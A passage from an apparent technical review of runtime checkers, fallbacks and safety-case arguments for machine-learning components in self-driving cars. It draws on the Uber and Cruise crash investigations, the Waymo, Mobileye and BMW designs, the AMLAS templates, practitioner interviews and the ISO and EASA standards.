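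The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered, and because the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system active. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the real car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to deal with pedestrians. Thatcham Research also recreated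 the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

With Volvo's system off, the only fallback was the employee. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance away began six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person.

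Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Its operators routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for it, so the company knew about the hazard, but its software made no allowance for it. The many uneventful trips had not shown what would happen when a person crossed in the dark while the software kept changing how it classified them and the operator was looking away.

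After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's system on. To resolve the incompatibility between the two systems, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's brake commands would take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

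### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in those documents and draws safety lessons.

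The taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and had checked whether either would cross its own path. It had not checked whether they might hit each other, although its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The software's collision checker predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before that impact, when the taxi was about 3.5 metres away. The system sent its first braking and steering commands 0.16 seconds later, and by the time of the impact the taxi had slowed by only half a mile an hour.

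Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by requesting braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the taxi could still physically have braked in time, and that some drivers would have slowed down when they saw a pedestrian stuck in traffic in the next lane, or when the Nissan hit her. A checker that looks only for objects already in the car's path cannot respond to those earlier warning signs.

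The taxi's response after the impact is easier to fault. A subsystem detected the collision and used object tracks from just before the impact to estimate which side of the car had been hit. But the woman was low on the ground, where the taxi's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem classified the collision as a side impact and had the taxi pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

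With a correct map, the taxi would not have moved to pull over, because it was already in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for a stopping place. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. An error in either the impact location or the map would have been harmless on its own in this situation.

Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop intended to reduce the chance of a further crash. Moving to the edge of the road may well be safer than stopping in a traffic lane when a taxi has a failing sensor, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the wheels. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for a remote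 operator. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

A much simpler check stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact. The woman's body was resisting the taxi's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Without the check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had shown her legs throughout, but the perception system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The wheel readings could not show that a person was there, but they did not depend on the perception system.

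Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered the collision detection subsystem in 950 vehicles. Cruise acknowledged that a car might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The company updated the subsystem and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still in the October crash. Finding out when the fault could recur took about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations because the circumstances were rare.

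To limit false alarms, Uber's system suppressed a response that might have been unnecessary, and the car barely slowed before hitting someone. In the Cruise crash, the car automatically carried out a usually helpful response when it should have stayed still. Designers therefore have to test the fallback in the situations that trigger it, including those where the system has misunderstood why the fallback is needed.

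### What companies deploy now

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, checks its learned driver's output before it reaches the controls. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer in the car that tests every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks one or risks a collision. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. In such systems, one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

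It is harder to establish how independent this layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the large model on which the company bases its onboard driver. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The same decoder generates signals for validating those paths.

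If the validation layer relies on those signals, it may accept a path towards a pedestrian whom the shared model failed to detect. It could also rely on a bad prediction. In Tempe, a check based on the car's own predictions would have approved the car's path until about 1.5 seconds before impact, because until then the system did not predict that the woman would enter the lane. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not specify whether it has its own perception system.

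Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, announced in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems. It now combines subsystems using a rule called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, which it describes as critical for safety. The guardian is a validity checker for the primary's output, and if it rejects that output, the car uses the fallback's instead.

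Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a talk at the CES 2025 trade show, explains that the system is meant to fail only when at least two subsystems do. The rule achieves this by tolerating any single error. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its output and the car uses the fallback's correct one. If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a good output, but the fallback supplies another. If only the fallback is wrong, the guardian accepts the primary's output and the car doesn't use the fallback.

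Suppose each of the three is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The system then fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

This is the same as for a two-out-of-three majority vote, but the rule also works for outputs such as steering paths, where two good answers may differ. With p at 1%, the system fails about 0.03% of the time. If a shared cause such as dense fog made the primary and guardian fail together even 0.1% of the time, the system's failure rate would rise to about 0.13%. Two errors also coincided in the Cruise crash, where the taxi would have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been right.

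According to Driving Vision News, Mobileye relies on this redundancy for rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. It aims to eliminate errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track if they pose an unreasonable risk. One of its examples is a baby lying in the road. By that reasoning, developers should test directly for a pedestrian on the ground in front of a taxi, however rarely that occurs.

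BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car itself under limited conditions, uses a more conventional arrangement. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), its main channel combines data from all the sensors and also accounts for passenger comfort. The system also calculates safety constraints from each sensor channel separately. If the car's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback path. Requiring two violations means that a false reading from one sensor won't cause an emergency stop, but if two sensors miss the same object, the car can fail to make a necessary stop. As in Simplex, the constraints also have to leave the fallback enough room to work.

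These checks, including the two from the accidents, depend on the parts they guard to different degrees:

| Check | What it examines | What it shares with the guarded part |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking, switched off in Tempe | Objects ahead, using its own radar and camera | The brakes |
| Cruise's wheel-speed check | Differences in how the wheels turn | No cameras, lidar or object tracks |
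| Waymo's validation layer | Every proposed path | Probably signals from the same model |
| Mobileye's guardian | Whether the primary's output is valid | Little, if the subsystems are truly separate |
| BMW's safety constraints | The car's current state | The sensors, though each gets its own calculation |

The most independent check in the table is also the crudest, and it took effect only after the taxi had dragged someone. Waymo's layer can reject a dangerous path before the car follows it, but this requires a good model of the surroundings, so the problem of checking perception without relying on perception remains.

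### What crash rates measure

Waymo publishes the most extensive crash statistics. In September 2026, it reported on more than 270 million driverless miles covered through the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

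The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, so it does not depend on judgments about blame. The benchmark is human drivers in the same areas over the same period, as Waymo (2026) explained with its previous figures, which covered 220 million miles to the end of March. This avoids comparing city taxis with cars on empty rural roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the 270 million miles. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

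These figures are strong evidence that the whole system causes or suffers far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but weak evidence about the validation layer. A rate of 0.7 per million miles could come from a car that would have the same rate without its checker, or from one that would have a rate of 7 if its checker didn't prevent 90% of its crashes. A software change that reduced the checker's coverage from 90% to 80% would double the second car's crash rate but make no difference to the first's. An outsider with only the crash rate could not tell the two cars apart or predict how retraining would affect either.

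The sensors, the maps, the choice of service area, a cautious driving style and other road users all affect the crash rate. A count of every crash regardless of fault includes those in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo car, which a check on the car's own path can seldom prevent. Such crashes can make up most of the record. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Those records would not have shown the danger of discarding an object's history or delaying the brakes.

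A good safety record also cannot show that a fallback works if the system seldom needs it. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. If no pedestrian is injured in five million miles, and injuries are independent events, the injury rate is below about 0.6 per million miles at 95% confidence. Those miles provide almost no information about how the car would behave after hitting somebody, because it had hardly ever been in that situation.

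Measures of failure also depend on what counts as a failure. Mobileye separates failures of perception from failures of driving policy, and defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This definition excludes wrong frames that do no harm, but also errors that were harmless only because a checker caught them or the road happened to be clear. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) describe the average time between failures as easy to understand and measure, but consider it unsettled how safe a self-driving car has to be.

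### The missing record of interventions

Accident reports explain individual failures in detail but omit the occasions on which the same parts worked. Suppose one checker stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous errors, while another stops none of ten. Each leaves ten accidents to investigate. Investigators will find that the checker failed in every case, but they cannot work out either checker's coverage without knowing how many errors it stopped.

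Near misses are also hard for outsiders to count. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports of the kind companies must file under a standing order. It also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. If a checker rejected a path before the car moved towards anybody, the public would have nothing to report.

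A useful log would record the path or output that the checker rejected, the reason for the rejection, the fallback that took over and what happened next. It would also include the distance driven and the software version, so that engineers could compare rates before and after retraining. Suppose a fleet logs 400 rejections in a million miles, and reviewers judge that 100 were justified. Three quarters of the rejections were then false alarms. If reviewers also find five dangerous outputs that the checker accepted, it caught 100 of 105 dangerous outputs, a coverage of about 95%. The log would also show how often the fallback itself made matters worse, which neither company's statistics showed before the two crashes.

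The five missed errors are the hardest to find because the checker raised no alarm for them, so somebody has to search ordinary driving as well as the rejections. Waymo already has an automated critic that could help. It searches driving logs for undesirable behaviour, including breaches of safety and traffic law. Waymo presents the critic as a way to keep the driver from "grading its own homework", but it builds the critic, the driver and the simulator from the same underlying model. If that model fails to detect a kind of object, the driver, the critic and any simulation of what would have happened without the checker could all miss it. Reviewers would need some evidence that doesn't depend on that model, such as human inspection of a random sample of logs or recordings from separate sensors.

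Waymo's published accounts include no figures for how often the validation layer rejects a path, how many rejections are justified or how often the car uses a fallback, and no other operator appears to publish them. Rejection counts alone would be easy to misread, because a company could lower its count by loosening its checker, and a strict checker around a good driver might reject more paths than a lax one around a bad driver. Companies would therefore also need to publish the share of rejections that were justified and an estimate of the errors the checker missed, all measured in the same way.

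## Safety cases, standards and practitioners: why deployment is called a gap

Even a company that publishes no figures on its checkers usually has to justify using them to someone, such as a regulator, a customer or its own safety board. It can do this with a safety case. To build one, engineers start with a claim about the whole system, such as that a car obeys road signs safely enough, and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

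Researchers have published templates for the part of this argument about learned components. The early ones cover data, training and testing in detail, but have much less on checkers, aggregators and fallbacks. In 2020 a group at the University of York said deployment needed more research. By 2025, members of the same group were assigning much of it to the safety case for the whole system.

### The claims that the first templates left open

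In the template by Picardi and colleagues, four claims support the claim that a learned component's effect on the safety of the system is acceptable:

- The model meets its safety requirements in the conditions it is meant for.
- The way engineers integrate the model into the system keeps its effect on safety acceptable.
- Monitoring during operation keeps that effect acceptable.
- Engineers manage updates so that the effect stays acceptable.

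Only the claim about the model has a supporting argument. In that argument, engineers have to justify their confidence in six things: the description of the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. The paper also gives examples of suitable evidence. In one, a classifier must stay at least 98% accurate when the camera lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm. Engineers add synthetic scratches to the training images, then scratch a real lens in a laboratory and collect test images through it.

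The claims about integration, monitoring and updates have no such examples. A developer who used the template could therefore produce a thorough argument about the model and have little to go on when arguing that its remaining errors would do no harm. Picardi and colleagues acknowledged this, calling deployment crucial to the completeness of the safety case. For ways to integrate a model, they referred readers to the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, which had listed six open challenges in deployment. Later work has moved some of these further than others:

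| Open challenge in 2019 | Progress since then | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting in good time that inputs have shifted away from the training data | Many detectors, with tests on images, vehicles and robots | Thresholds that work on threats the developers did not foresee |
| Recording what investigators need after an accident | Detailed reconstructions of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes | Public records of rejected outputs and missed errors |
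| Measuring confidence in an output | Better calibration, and statistical limits on false alarms | Reliable confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
| Designing checkers that protect safety without restricting the model too much | Measurements of both coverage and false alarms | A checker for perception that does well on both |
| Knowing how independent models can be when developers train them on the same data | Direct counts of shared errors | Estimates for very rare joint failures |
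| Monitoring and controlling diversity across a fleet | Little in the work covered here | A way to decide how much diversity a fleet needs |

Researchers have made the most progress on whether models' errors are independent, but the answer is discouraging because models share far more errors than independent ones would. The question about fleets has seen the least progress. If every car runs the same software, a fault in one is in all of them, as when Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles.

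Updates also had little support in 2019. Of the 12 deployment methods that Ashmore and colleagues tabulated, only two helped with updating a model. They suggested that this might be because hardly any manufacturer had a large autonomous fleet. They described three ways to manage the change. A car can install the update while parked, empty and locked. A system that cannot stop can run two identical channels and update one while the other is live. Some programming languages also let engineers replace code while it is running. None of these shows that a checker still catches errors after the model changes, and Terrosi and colleagues later found that it may not.

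### Two versions of AMLAS

The York group developed its templates into a six-stage method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The last stage, which covers deployment, differs considerably between the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues and the 2025 journal paper by Paterson and colleagues.

The 2021 guidance requires developers to keep an "erroneous behaviour log". In it they record the wrong outputs and internal states they expect from the model, based on testing and verification results, and wrong inputs that the rest of the system might supply. An entry for a pedestrian detector might note that it loses people for a few frames when they pass behind a parked car. The safety case must show that the log is sufficient and that the system will detect and respond acceptably to any listed behaviour that could violate a safety requirement.

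This is close to a template for a checker and its fallback. Its weak point is the log, because if developers fail to predict an error, the argument can look complete without any way to detect or respond to that error. To cover the San Francisco crash, Cruise's developers would have needed an entry for the car having lost track of a pedestrian on the ground in front of it.

In the 2025 paper, a "deployment assumptions log" replaces the erroneous behaviour log. It records the conditions under which the test results should still hold, such as the processor, sensor type, software libraries and input range. Developers then argue that any hardware or software differences are harmless, that the integration tests are sufficient and the component passes them, and that a process will deal with violated assumptions throughout the system's life.

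Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector. Its developers built it with the software library TensorFlow, but the car's small computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's weights less precisely. The developers therefore repeat the verification on the car's hardware to confirm that the detector still meets its requirements.

| | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
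|---|---|---|
| Main record | Predicted wrong inputs, outputs and internal states | Assumptions about hardware, software, sensors and inputs |
| Integration tests | Scenarios such as changing lanes or crossing a roundabout | Verification repeated on the deployment hardware |
| When something goes wrong | The system detects the predicted error and responds acceptably | Monitoring finds a violated requirement or assumption, and the wider system recovers |
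| Redundancy and recovery | Possible responses within the component's argument | Obligations of the wider system |

Repeating the tests on the car's computer can show that the detector works as well there as in the laboratory, but the detector may still miss the sign in 5% of frames. The 2021 log was meant to make developers plan for those misses. Paterson and colleagues require the wider system to have recovery mechanisms, such as a switch to another component or operating mode. However, they place these among the "system-level" obligations, and their stop-sign example does not develop a monitor or a recovery action.

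They also ask for online monitoring, which compares the component's performance in use with its safety requirements. This is difficult because a car, for example, cannot calculate the share of frames in which it missed a stop sign unless it knows where the stop signs are. After detecting a sign at 10 metres, it can count the earlier frames in which the detector missed it, but this leaves out every sign the detector never found. A map of stop signs would reveal some of those. Online monitoring therefore needs an independent source of information, just as a checker does. Paterson and colleagues list how to develop monitoring mechanisms among the open questions.

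Offline monitoring, which looks for changes in how and where people use the system, can reveal hazards that nobody predicted. The paper's example is a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During use, people discovered that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so a log of predicted errors would probably have omitted it too.

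### A gap or a division of labour?

Leaving fallbacks to the wider system is reasonable. The developers of a sign detector cannot decide whether a car should brake, slow down or alert its driver, because the right response depends on the traffic, the brakes and the other sensors. If each team designed its own emergency response, the responses could conflict. Uber had to switch off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the car could not prioritise commands from two systems.

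The division can also make the learned component's task easier. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to account for redundancy when setting requirements for a model, since a conventional component that does part of the job may reduce what the model has to achieve. Paterson and colleagues see more danger in asking whether the technology is safe while neglecting the system it belongs to.

The division fails when the argument depends on a fact that neither team has to establish, such as whether false detections are independent. The stop-sign detector is allowed to report a nonexistent sign in just under 1% of frames because the decision component has many frames in which to confirm a detection. Suppose the decision component stops the car after three detections in a row, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. If false detections are independent, three in a row will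 occur about once in nine hours of driving. If each false detection lasts for ten frames, the same 1% rate will cause about 108 false stops an hour.

In both cases the detector meets its requirement and the decision component works as designed. The safety case also needs a claim about how long false detections last. Only the detector's developers have the data to support that claim, but only the designers of the decision component know that it matters.

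Coverage raises the same difficulty because it depends on both the checker and the component. The checker's builders need to know which inputs the model gets wrong, how often, and what changes when its developers retrain it. An erroneous behaviour log would give them much of this. They might learn from an assumptions log that the detector is for daylight use, but that log need not list the detector's daylight errors.

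Paterson and colleagues are therefore right about who should be responsible for redundancy and recovery, but a gap remains. Covering a checker in the wider system's safety case does not give the people writing that case the error data they need or a method for showing that the checker works.

### A worked argument for a checker

Suppose a car controls its own speed and compares every speed limit reading with a map. The checker accepts any reading at or below the map's limit, so that the car obeys temporary limits at roadworks. It rejects any higher reading, and the car keeps to the map's limit. The engineers want to claim that the car will act on a limit higher than the real one at no more than one sign in 5,000. That claim needs at least four others to support it:

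| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers have predicted the ways in which the detector can read a limit too high. | Test errors sorted by type of sign, weather and cause; a hazard analysis; reports of new errors from cars in service |
| The checker detects enough of these errors in time. | Coverage measured on the detector's actual errors; the age and accuracy of the map; the delay before a rejection |
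| Keeping to the map's limit is a safe response. | The rate of false alarms; simulations and track tests of a car that holds a lower speed than the traffic around it |
| The checker and the detector do not fail together too often. | A list of the data, software and hardware they share; a count of signs at which the camera and the map are both wrong |

Whether the system meets its target can depend on whether the map's errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose the detector reads the limit too high at 0.5% of signs. The checker then has to catch 96% of these errors to meet the target. The map is right for 98% of signs, so it would be good enough if the errors were independent.

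But suppose the other 2% are temporary signs at roadworks, where the map still shows the old, higher limit. These signs are often dirty or stand at odd angles, so the detector reads 5% of them as the old limit. The checker misses all of these errors because the map shows the same limit. Its coverage is therefore 80%, and the car acts on too high a limit at one sign in 1,000, five times the target. A team that assessed the map and the detector separately would have approved the design. The engineers could restrict the claim to permanent signs or add live data about roadworks.

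The 2021 version of AMLAS has claims similar to the first three rows of the table but no separate claim about independence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give independence more weight in a template for monitors they wrote at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. For their example of a learned sensor inside a monitor architecture, the template includes claims that the sensor has the properties it needs, that the guards detect when it is leaving its permitted operating region, and that a recovery action brings the system back. A further claim is that these parts achieve safety in combination. To justify this, engineers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a guard and a sensor that rely on the same data stream.

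Bloomfield and colleagues divide guards into three kinds. An environment guard detects conditions in which the sensor performs badly. A health guard checks the model's state, and a behaviour guard checks the model's inputs and outputs against limits. One possible health guard makes small changes to the parts of the input that influence the output most, then counts how often the label stays the same. If changing a few pixels changes the model's label for a speed sign from 30 to 80, the system should not rely on that label. This test would be a poor environment guard, because a model can give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label however the pixels change.

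The template also makes engineers record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues collected examples at workshops with outside experts:

- The guard may take too long to complete its checks.
- The guard and the sensor may find the same situations difficult.
- An overzealous guard may make the wider system unsafe.
- The guard may become out of date as the sensor or its surroundings change.

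Engineers then look for evidence against each defeater, change the design, or weaken the claim. In the map example, roadworks are a defeater of the independence claim. Writing the doubt down gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, though it does not resolve the doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues do not develop the claim about recovery. In their example, conventional software carries out the recovery actions, so they expect traditional engineering to show that these actions work. That is reasonable for the code, but choosing the right action can still depend on perception. Cruise's software misjudged where the taxi had hit the pedestrian, so the taxi pulled over, as it was designed to do after certain collisions, and harmed her.

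They are more cautious about combining sensors, and ask for evidence that limits how far the sensors' errors depend on each other.

### Assumptions that nobody can check before deployment

Some of the evidence in such an argument cannot exist until the system is in use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. To test a detector, engineers hold back examples of unfamiliar objects and count how many it flags. They can also vary the number of known novelties used in training to estimate how much adding more would help.

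These results apply to future novelties only if the examples represent them, and nobody can establish that before deployment. A network tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task. For example, one that distinguishes speed limits by their digits may not encode the colour of the border. If a country introduced advisory limits with a blue border, the network could treat them as ordinary limits, and a novelty detector that relied on its features would not flag them. Collecting more novel examples does not solve this problem, because developers usually want to train the model on any they find, after which the examples are no longer novel.

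Testing whether a detector recognises the edge of the operational domain is easier, because engineers can list many ways to leave the domain and have separate teams collect examples of each. But this detector may also depend on a learned component, for instance to recognise fog in a camera image, and will then make errors too.

A safety case written before deployment is therefore partly a prediction. Hawkins and colleagues describe one way to test it, a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in control. In the map example, the engineers could record every decision the checker would have made and have people verify the limit at each sign. If the car would not have acted on too high a limit at any of 15,000 signs, that result would support the target of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the signs were independent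 and representative of future driving. A fleet could pass that many signs quickly, but mostly on the roads it already uses, so the sample might not represent driving elsewhere.

The National Academies also call for an "outer loop", in which developers detect new kinds of object while the system is in use, collect data on them and retrain the system. This is necessary in places such as public roads, where new objects will keep appearing. Engineers can therefore never finish assessing the checker, because they have to measure its coverage again after each retraining.

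A car also has options between accepting an output and rejecting it. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and move closer for a better view. At night it can turn up its headlights. These responses to a false alarm are less disruptive than a full stop, but the safety case must show that the car still has room to stop if the object turns out to be dangerous.

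The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training gives too little weight to rare events, and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. They do not think the surrounding system can make up for every weakness in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, prefer to minimise trust in learned components.

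### What practitioners say about building checkers

Two interview studies show how engineers deal with these problems at work. Both are small, and neither measures how common any practice is.

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two were academic researchers with industry experience. The companies in the study worked on telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and the optimisation of neural networks. From the interviews, Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges in six groups.

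Half of the interviewees had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. They could obtain a confidence score, for instance, but did not know how it related to whether the output was correct. Four said they could only treat the model as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not reveal how it worked. An engineer who cannot see inside the model cannot trace how an internal fault leads to a wrong output, so any log of expected errors has to come from testing the model from outside.

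Monitors also use computing power, which is scarce in a car. One engineer suggested that a monitor might have to run on a separate device. The same engineer said that putting detections through a second check reduced the share of real objects the system reported. SMIRK's checker had this effect when it discarded thousands of correct pedestrian detections.

Another interviewee said that developers often base the safety argument on a conventional monitor because existing standards do not suit learned models. The interviewee objected that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead" and thought it should depend on both. Developers can therefore end up relying on the monitor because they have no accepted way to make claims about the model, even if nobody has shown that the monitor is good enough to support the safety argument.

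Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues interviewed five experienced practitioners from Finnish companies in October 2020 for *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Each interview took about two hours, and each person drew on several projects. Most of the projects were for businesses such as media companies and banks, where a wrong output might cost money or, as one respondent put it, mean "looking stupid". The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary software practice than about safety-critical systems.

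The respondents rarely used checkers that rejected unusual inputs. Only one had tested inputs for novelty, and valued this mainly as a way to find new training data. All five mentioned tracking the statistics of inputs over time, although this was not on Myllyaho and colleagues' list of designs to ask about. Such tracking shows when a model is becoming out of date. A video service can wait for that evidence, but a car also needs protection from single wrong outputs, such as a misread road sign, which tracking cannot provide.

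The respondents found limits on outputs more useful than limits on inputs. For example, a booking system should never put two passengers in the same seat, and managers may refuse to approve automatic pricing without a maximum and minimum price. They warned against adding too many limits, because the system might then return only the answers its developers expected. One respondent had used a default output as a fallback, such as a media site's most popular items when the recommender failed.

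Four of the five practitioners had seen voting in use, usually inside a single model with one output, so the rest of the software had no access to the individual votes. Voting this way may improve accuracy, but it hides disagreements that could reveal errors, which Machida considered the main benefit of diverse models. Cost was another obstacle, since many companies struggle to maintain even one model.

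Some obstacles were organisational. Respondents described data scientists who did not realise how much ordinary software surrounded their model, and software engineers who thought they could not contribute to machine learning. If the two groups are similarly separated in safety-critical work, the people who design the checker may never learn about the model's errors. Some customers also became nervous when developers raised fault tolerance early in a project.

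These interviews are several years old, and Waymo, Mobileye and BMW have since described checkers in their own systems. The studies still help explain why a template alone may not be enough. An engineer can copy a claim that the monitor is adequate, but still has to decide what to measure, then get the data from another team or company.

### What standards ask of the architecture

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but relies on a sound development process for software, as one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees explained. A learned component fits neither approach well. Its errors are systematic, like those of software, but even a sound process leaves a rate of wrong outputs that engineers have to measure, as they would for hardware.

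In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers data, testing, architectural measures and measures during operation, so car makers have a document that addresses both the model and the system around it. It is a publicly available specification, an interim document that ISO must later confirm, revise or replace.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies across industries. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. The second approach is the principle behind runtime assurance. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned to follow it with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can set requirements.

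In 2024 the European aviation regulator, EASA, issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In it, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which they have established the system's performance. EASA opened a consultation on more formal material in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE had not yet published their joint standard by then, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard covers the process for developing a learned component, but its format did not allow it to teach engineers about architecture. Designers who want to put a less assured model inside a highly assured wrapper therefore still depend on aviation's general rules for dividing assurance levels.

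The coverage a checker needs depends on how often the learned component errs, how much harm its errors could do and how good the fallback is, so a general standard cannot set it. Engineers have to work it out for each system, using error data from the component's developers and hazard data from the designers of the rest of the system.
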